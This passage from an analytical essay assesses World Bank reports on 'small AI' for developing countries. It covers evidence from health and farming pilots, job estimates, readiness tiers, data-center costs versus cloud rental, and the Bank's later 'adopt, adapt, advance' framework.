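The evidence for PROMPTS is stronger because mothers changed their behavior in a trial. The service answers questions in Swahili through UlizaLlama, an adaptation of Meta's open Llama model, and more than 3 million people have enrolled. The World Bank does not state whether PROMPTS used UlizaLlama during the trial. If it did not, the trial supports the messaging service but provides little evidence about the AI.

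**Farming.** The offline app diagnosed crop problems from leaves better than trained advisers did, which is a real achievement. But the comparison did not measure harvests or income, and Kim and Qiang say only that such tools "can help" farmers improve their yields. The World Bank's best financial result in farming is from the Indian state of Telangana, where AI weather forecasts saved small farmers as much as $560 each. That figure is also a maximum, and it does not necessarily support the case for small AI, because a forecast sent to a basic phone can be made on a large computer.

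The World Bank acknowledges that the gains in public services so far come largely from predictive AI, the older kind that classifies or forecasts. This supports the case for small AI built for narrow tasks more than the case for small general-purpose chatbots.

General advice is riskier. In a study of entrepreneurs in Kenya, Otis and colleagues found that AI assistance helped some and hurt others. The World Bank cites the study as evidence that AI can raise the output of top performers while making other people less productive. A plausible explanation is that stronger business owners are better at recognizing which suggestions to ignore. Kim and Nagao say that another Kenyan tool, which analyzes small merchants' mobile payments, helps them earn more, but they give no study design or figures. An average gain from such a tool could hide losses among the people it should help most.

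### Objections and replies

One objection to small AI is that it could leave poor countries with inferior tools while rich ones use the best. The Bank mainly replies that a model need only be good enough for its task, and that the realistic alternative is often no expert at all. Kim and Nagao point to Nigeria, which has one doctor for every 9,000 patients. A start-up there has equipped hospital wards with small computers that turn doctors' speech into clinical notes offline. The wards can still use them when the internet connection fails, whereas they would lose access to a frontier model in a distant data center.

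The reply is less convincing where people are already online. Most users of four leading chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini) in 2025 were in developing countries, according to the World Bank's 2026 study. These people have chosen large models, and they might not want a weaker local chatbot that their government paid for. Small models make most sense where the connection is poor, the data are sensitive or the task is narrow.

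Local developers also depend on others to release models they can adapt, the way PROMPTS adapted Llama. The World Bank finds that open models have made up a steadily smaller share of notable new models since 2020.

Kim and Nagao ask why so few start-ups with working products reach a large market. They blame a lack of finance, customers and mentors, and say the technology "is not the constraint". In its August press release, the World Bank (2026) instead says that many pilots are under way, but the bigger challenge is "knowing which ones deliver results". The evidence above supports the World Bank's view. For example, a health ministry has good reason to hesitate over a screening app if it doesn't know the false-alarm rate.

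The Bank's online AI Repository has more than 100 examples from over 65 countries. It is useful for finding ideas, but a list of projects cannot show which ones work. By the World Bank's count, only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Jobs* (2026), a session with Banga and Singapore's president planned for the October meetings, was still about moving from pilots to wide use.

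When an interviewer in Singapore asked Banga how small AI could spread while 600 million Africans lack electricity, he agreed that power had to come first. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, also said in Bangkok that governments must first provide power and digital infrastructure. Both statements are hard to reconcile with the claim that small AI bypasses traditional barriers.

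In Sub-Saharan Africa, 32 percent of rural schools lack regular electricity and 68 percent lack consistent internet access. Reading is another barrier, since 89 percent of 10-year-olds in the region cannot read and understand a simple text. A tutor that works through written messages will not help most of those children until they learn to read. Voice tools avoid this problem, but Ask Viamo Anything needs a large model to offer voice.

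Places with the fewest experts have the most to gain from AI advice, but they are also the least able to check it, so mistakes can go unnoticed. The World Bank argues that a model with a single task is easier to test and therefore easier to trust. Easier testing helps before launch, but conditions change afterward, and more than half of the government agencies the Bank surveyed in poorer countries have no system for evaluating how their AI performs.

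The design of the service can limit the damage from the AI's mistakes. In the Indonesian example, a doctor sees the picture and makes the decision. Laboratory tests can correct the tuberculosis app's false alarms but not its missed cases, because a sick person it clears may go home untested. A farmer who follows wrong advice about a pesticide may not find out until the harvest.

### Small AI and jobs

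The World Bank's estimates for 2026 offer some support for Banga's optimism about employment. In low- and middle-income countries, generative AI could automate 4.5 percent of jobs and make workers meaningfully more productive in another 16.2 percent, or 3.6 jobs helped for each one at risk. In high-income countries, it could help 18.7 percent of jobs, but that is only 1.3 for each one at risk.

The 2026 study is inconsistent about these figures. In the foreword, Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, says "more than a third" of jobs in high-income economies are open to automation, over twice the 14.2 percent in the Bank's press release. For developing economies he says "less than a tenth", which is consistent with 4.5 percent but much less precise.

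Both sets of numbers describe which existing jobs AI could affect. They don't forecast employment, because an employer whose workers become more productive may or may not hire more of them. They are also of little use for judging small AI, because generative AI mostly affects office work, whereas many of the Bank's small AI examples concern farming and basic health care, where a tool often does something nobody was doing before. Banga's claim of no job losses is plausible in those cases, but it can't be checked against these estimates.

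They also don't come close to solving the problem Banga describes. He says the number of new jobs could reach 600 million rather than the forecast 400 million, but that would still leave 600 million young people without one. His plan for creating jobs starts with infrastructure, good government and private investment, and small AI plays only a supporting role.

The greater threat to jobs is premature deprofessionalization, which comes from large models that foreign clients can use instead of outsourced workers. A developing country cannot avoid this threat by choosing small AI for its farms and clinics.

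## The policy advice and what has followed it

The closing chapter of the 2025 report moves from small AI to what governments should build for later, and its advice depends on each country's "AI readiness".

### Sorting countries by readiness

The Bank takes its readiness levels from the Global AI Index, which the news company Tortoise Media compiles. The index gives each country two scores, one for *scale* (its total AI capacity) and one for *intensity* (capacity per person). China and the United States lead on scale, while Israel, Singapore and Switzerland do well on intensity. The Bank plots one score against the other and labels each country's readiness high, medium or low. Brazil and Estonia are in the middle, and Ethiopia and Kenya are near the bottom.

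Scale matters most for a country that wants to invent AI, because a large home market attracts investors and justifies expensive research. Intensity better indicates whether AI reaches ordinary firms and clinics. A populous country can score well on scale and still have little AI outside a few cities.

The Bank doesn't state the scores that separate the three levels. It also doesn't rate countries on the 4Cs themselves, so a ministry can't tell from its country's level which of the four is holding the country back. The chapter describes Kenya as low-income, although the Bank classifies it as lower-middle-income.

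These are the main priorities for each level:

| | Low readiness | Medium readiness | High readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI activity | Adopt | Adopt and adapt | Adopt, adapt and innovate |
| Connectivity | Electricity for all; better and cheaper broadband; devices | Faster broadband; exchange points where local networks swap traffic | Faster broadband; support for local digital firms |
| Compute | Mostly foreign data centers and cloud services | Domestic data centers; shared regional centers or data embassies for small countries | AI chips, supercomputers and AI data centers |
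| Context | Translation and existing models; better official statistics | Local data in chosen fields; customized open models | Local data in all major fields; advanced domestic models |
| Competency | Basic and intermediate digital skills | Intermediate and advanced skills; keeping talent | Advanced AI skills; leading researchers; keeping talent |

For Kenya, this means wiring homes and schools, making phones cheaper, renting computing power abroad, using existing models and teaching basic skills. But Kenyan developers have already gone further. PROMPTS, the maternal health service, adapted an open-weight model, a step listed in the table for countries with medium readiness. Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42 have also announced a $1 billion geothermal-powered data center campus in the country, according to Bonik Barta's *AI could lift Sub-Saharan Africa’s economy 4 percent if power, internet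 improve*. The levels make more sense as a guide to public spending than as a limit on what a country's firms should try.

### Networks, data and skills

The Bank's first recommendation for countries without basic connectivity is high-speed broadband. A growing number of undersea cables reach Africa, but too few lines carry the data inland, so much of the capacity goes unused. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) add that open-access networks, which competing internet companies can all use, could lower prices.

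The Bank also suggests lower taxes on devices, targeted subsidies and financing schemes with manufacturers. Most people who are offline already have network coverage, so help with devices may do more for them than building more masts. A tax cut is simple to administer, but much of the benefit would go to people who would have bought a phone anyway. The government can direct subsidies to people who need them, but only if it can identify those people.

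On context, the report mainly advises medium-readiness countries to customize open models rather than build new ones. It advises low-readiness countries to collect local data with global companies and improve their official statistics. The Bank's 2026 study supports this emphasis on data, because governments most often cited data quality and availability as the barrier to using AI. The World Bank now recommends that agencies digitize their administrative records, which would be useful even if they never bought an AI system.

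The advice to rely on translation is more open to dispute. A chatbot can translate a question from a local language into English, answer it and translate the answer back, so nobody has to train a new model. The economic argument is that a data set costs roughly the same to make however many people speak the language. A $1 million data set would cost 2 cents a speaker for a language with 50 million speakers and $20 a speaker for one with 50,000. A company would probably never recover its money on the smaller language.

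But translation software has to learn from text in both languages, so it works worst for the languages where it is most needed. It also can't supply local knowledge. The diagnostic tool that ordered too many laboratory tests in Nigeria would have ordered just as many if it had been perfectly translated into Hausa. Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, has shown that volunteers who speak a language can build much of the data, even without formal training in AI. That lowers the cost, and later developers can reuse what the volunteers publish.

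Commercial return is therefore the wrong way to judge a public data set. But a government still has to choose what to collect, and for a very small language, recording speech for one health line may be better than attempting a general-purpose collection.

The skills advice starts with digital literacy in compulsory education. The Bank wants schools to teach pupils to question AI's answers, because relying too much on AI may make people think less for themselves. For countries at medium readiness, the priorities are training for small firms, more instructors and regular updates to the curriculum. The models are South Korea's Meister schools, which match vocational courses to employers' needs, and Singapore's SkillsFuture program.

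The Bank proposes research grants, tax incentives and competitive salaries at public institutes to keep experts from leaving. These measures are meant for high-readiness countries, and the Bank has no equivalent advice for low-readiness ones. The omission is hard to justify, since a country with only a few dozen AI specialists is hurt most by losing them.

### Building data centers or renting

A government that builds its own data center controls the equipment and has a guaranteed supply of computing power. It also has to pay for buildings, cooling, backup systems and new chips every few years. Renting from a cloud company costs little at the start and lets customers add capacity as needed. But over many years of heavy use, renting can cost more than owning. Customers may also find it hard to leave, because they have built their software around one company's tools and must pay to move their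 data out.

The World Bank describes renting computing power as "pricey", reporting that Amazon charges $98 an hour for a machine powered by "an NVIDIA H100 chip" and $0.004 for its cheapest ordinary machine. But the H100 machine at that price had eight chips, so each cost about $12 an hour. Amazon also cut the machine's price by 44 percent in June 2025, five months before the report came out, to about $55 an hour, or $7 per chip. Even at the old price, a team could rent the whole machine for a day for about $2,350, and a day is often long enough to adapt a small open model.

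Whether owning chips is cheaper than renting them depends mostly on how much they are used. Cassava Technologies, an African company, has a $700 million deal with NVIDIA to deploy 12,000 AI chips in five African countries, or about $58,000 per chip. At that price, an owner would need to run a chip around the clock for about a year to match the cost of renting one at $7 an hour. If the chip were used only a fifth of the time, it would take nearly five years, and by then the chip would be well behind the newest models. This comparison leaves out electricity and staff, so it understates the cost of owning.

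Weak local demand is therefore the strongest argument against national data centers in small, poor countries and for regional centers that pool the demand of several countries. The Bank warns of "costly, underused infrastructure", but its leading example of local benefits is Northern Virginia, the densest cluster of data centers in the world. Virginia's data centers provided nearly 15,000 direct jobs in 2018 and paid $600 million in state and local taxes, according to a technology trade association. They serve customers across the world's richest cloud market, so a center in Malawi or Laos could not expect to produce similar jobs or tax revenue.

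Power is the other main constraint. Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore have all paused new data centers to protect their grids, even though their electricity is far more reliable than most developing countries'. But a data center can also help a weak grid. Andrew Tiffin of the IMF thinks such projects could speed up electrification because lenders are willing to finance them. A power company can borrow more easily when it has a large customer, although nearby households gain only if the new lines reach them too. In *Data Center and AI Investment Landscape in EMDEs*, a World Bank Group study of emerging market and developing economies, Aykut, Jung and colleagues (2026) call on governments to plan data centers and grid investment together.

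South Korea instead subsidizes renting, with vouchers that give AI start-ups up to $33,000 of credit with local cloud companies. At $98 an hour, the full credit rents the eight-chip machine for two weeks, enough for experiments but not for training a large model. Some Chinese cities have promised vouchers worth $140,000 to $280,000. The Bank cautions that vouchers shift the cost to taxpayers, tend to favor established start-ups and do nothing to increase the supply of chips. A country without its own cloud companies would also find it hard to copy Korea, since the subsidy would go abroad. Start-ups in developing countries often leave free credits unused because they lack the skills to run software in the cloud.

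In 2017 Estonia opened a "data embassy" in a Luxembourg data center, where it keeps backups of important government data and digital services on machines it owns. An agreement between the two countries gives the site the same rights as an ordinary embassy. This settles whose law applies, but each data embassy needs its own treaty and trust between the two countries. Because the site is for backups, it shows that a state can keep legal control of data abroad but doesn't show that it can run its AI there.

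Advocates of "sovereign AI" want countries to control the data, models and computing they depend on, and many would reject the advice to rent. The Bank concedes that data in a foreign data center comes under foreign law and that foreign authorities may gain access to it. But building at home gives only partial control. NVIDIA had 92 percent of the market for data center AI chips in 2023, so a government that owns its data center still depends on an American supplier and American export rules. A sensible compromise is to keep tax, health and security records on machines under national control and rent capacity for everything else. Open-weight models also make it easier to switch cloud companies.

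### What comes first, and what it costs

The Bank's closing chapter doesn't give the cost of any of these proposals. Without costs, a government can't judge whether the investment is "no-regret", because that depends on what else the money could buy. *Economic growth in Sub-Saharan Africa gains momentum, even as global headwinds persist* (Lute, 2026) reports that the region's public debt is about 57 percent of GDP and that servicing it is crowding out spending on hospitals, schools and roads. A finance minister in that position needs to know what a kilometer of fiber or a thousand trained teachers would cost.

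The report is clearer about what countries should do first. Van Trotsenburg calls connectivity "the indispensable baseline", and the Bank advises the least-connected countries to improve broadband before they build data centers. Within each readiness level, though, the report lists priorities without ranking them.

Not everyone in the World Bank Group puts connectivity first. Obinna Isiadinso leads data center investment at the International Finance Corporation, the Group's private-sector arm. The Guardian Nigeria's *Africa’s digital capacity lags as 1.4b people shares 1% compute power* quotes him as saying that Africa has moved from a "connectivity gap" to a "compute gap". That may be true for a bank or software firm in Lagos that already has fast internet. It is much less convincing for the region as a whole, because some 900 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa are still offline.

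The IMF's economists take a view closer to that of the 2025 report. They estimate that AI could raise Sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4 percent over a decade if electricity, internet access and digital skills improve. Without those improvements, the gain could be negligible, according to Engineering News' *AI could lift Sub-Saharan Africa economy 4% if power, internet improve* (2026).

### Taxes, work and risk

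The World Bank also asks governments to prepare for AI's effects on incomes. It suggests taxing labor less and capital gains, corporate profits and wealth more, and using the money for retraining and social programs. It acknowledges that capital moves abroad easily, that many developing countries have weak tax offices and large informal sectors, and that most could not afford a universal basic income. It therefore raises the idea of international funds to share AI's gains, but does not propose who would pay into them.

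For workers, the Bank recommends lifelong learning and clearer rights for people who find work through apps. Its main example is a 2024 European Union directive that bars companies from dismissing such workers on an algorithm's decision alone. The chapter mistakenly cites a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models for the directive's aims. The bigger problem is enforcement, which the Bank accepts is harder where most work is informal.

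On safety, the Bank puts practical capacity ahead of new laws. It advises governments to follow international standards, set up ways to report and respond to AI incidents, and make someone accountable for systems in critical sectors such as health and finance. The risks it lists include leaks of personal data, AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend, and AI help with making biological or chemical weapons. Most developing countries can do little about the weapons risk on their own because they don't build the models, but they can refuse to deploy a system in a hospital until someone has tested it there.

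### From the 4Cs to "adopt, adapt, advance"

Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) reports that Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, warned in June 2026 that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries if developing economies lack what they need to benefit from it. The *World Development Report 2026*, published in August, sets out three steps: adopt existing tools, adapt them to local conditions and, over time, advance the technology itself.

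This closely resembles the 2025 sequence of adoption, adaptation and innovation, but the last step is narrower. The World Bank now defines "advancing" as building the most advanced models and their infrastructure, and says this is not a realistic near-term goal for most developing countries. The Bank is also more definite about where money should go, and expects adaptation to bring the largest benefits.

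The 2026 study no longer organizes its advice around the 4Cs. Most of their content now falls under "complements", a broader category that also includes institutions. The study gives government three roles. As an enabler, government builds foundations; as a user, it tests and buys AI for public services; and as a regulator, it starts with voluntary standards and existing laws. The user role is the most useful addition, because the earlier report gave little guidance on how a ministry should choose between competing products.

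The new framework also deals with a problem that the 4Cs don't cover. In the Bank's survey, the main reasons businesses gave for not adopting or expanding AI were lack of information and lack of finance.

The Bank now insists on speed. It says steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, whereas middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months. The comparison exaggerates the contrast, because it sets the spread of whole technologies against visits to one website and uses different groups of countries. Gaurav Nayyar, who directed the study, says "the window to get this right is narrow", yet the study also describes putting the complements in place as slow and continuous work. Both can be true, but urgency favors spending a budget on tools that can be bought now over complements that take years to put in place.

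Low-income countries have the most to gain from AI but are the least prepared for it. The World Bank found that more than 80 countries had published national AI strategies by mid-2026, but Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries to have done so. Having a strategy is also little indication of whether a country's schools have electricity.

### Advice to Africa and the Bank's own support

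The Bank made AI the theme of its October 2026 economic update for Sub-Saharan Africa. The summary in the World Bank's *Regional Economic Updates* (2026) identifies "adopting and adapting practical AI solutions" as the greatest near-term opportunity while countries strengthen electricity, connectivity, skills, data, computing, institutions and governance.

The advice on computing is more specific than it was in 2025. Sub-Saharan Africa has 0.6 percent of the world's data center capacity, and only 5 percent of its centers are ready for AI. *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, a World Bank blog post on the regional updates, recommends that African countries share the high fixed costs of digital infrastructure. This is better advice than a national data center for each country, because the cost of using a chip depends heavily on how busy it is. But sharing requires governments to let data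 cross borders, and Ajay Banga expects them to become more protective of their data.

In the developing economies of Europe and Central Asia, the Bank puts more weight on other obstacles, namely a lack of managerial skills and organizations that are slow to change. In India, about 23 percent of formal firms report using some form of AI, compared with 43 percent in the United States, and the gap is wider for advanced uses.

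The Bank's own spending on AI is much harder to determine. Its web page on this work, *Data and AI*, describes support for data centers, cloud services, governance and small AI projects, but gives no amounts. The large African deals with published prices, in Kenya and by Cassava, are private.

The Bank also links its AI agenda to Mission 300, a joint program to bring electricity to 300 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa by 2030. AI will need that power, but so will refrigerators, pumps and lights, and the program's budget is for energy rather than AI.
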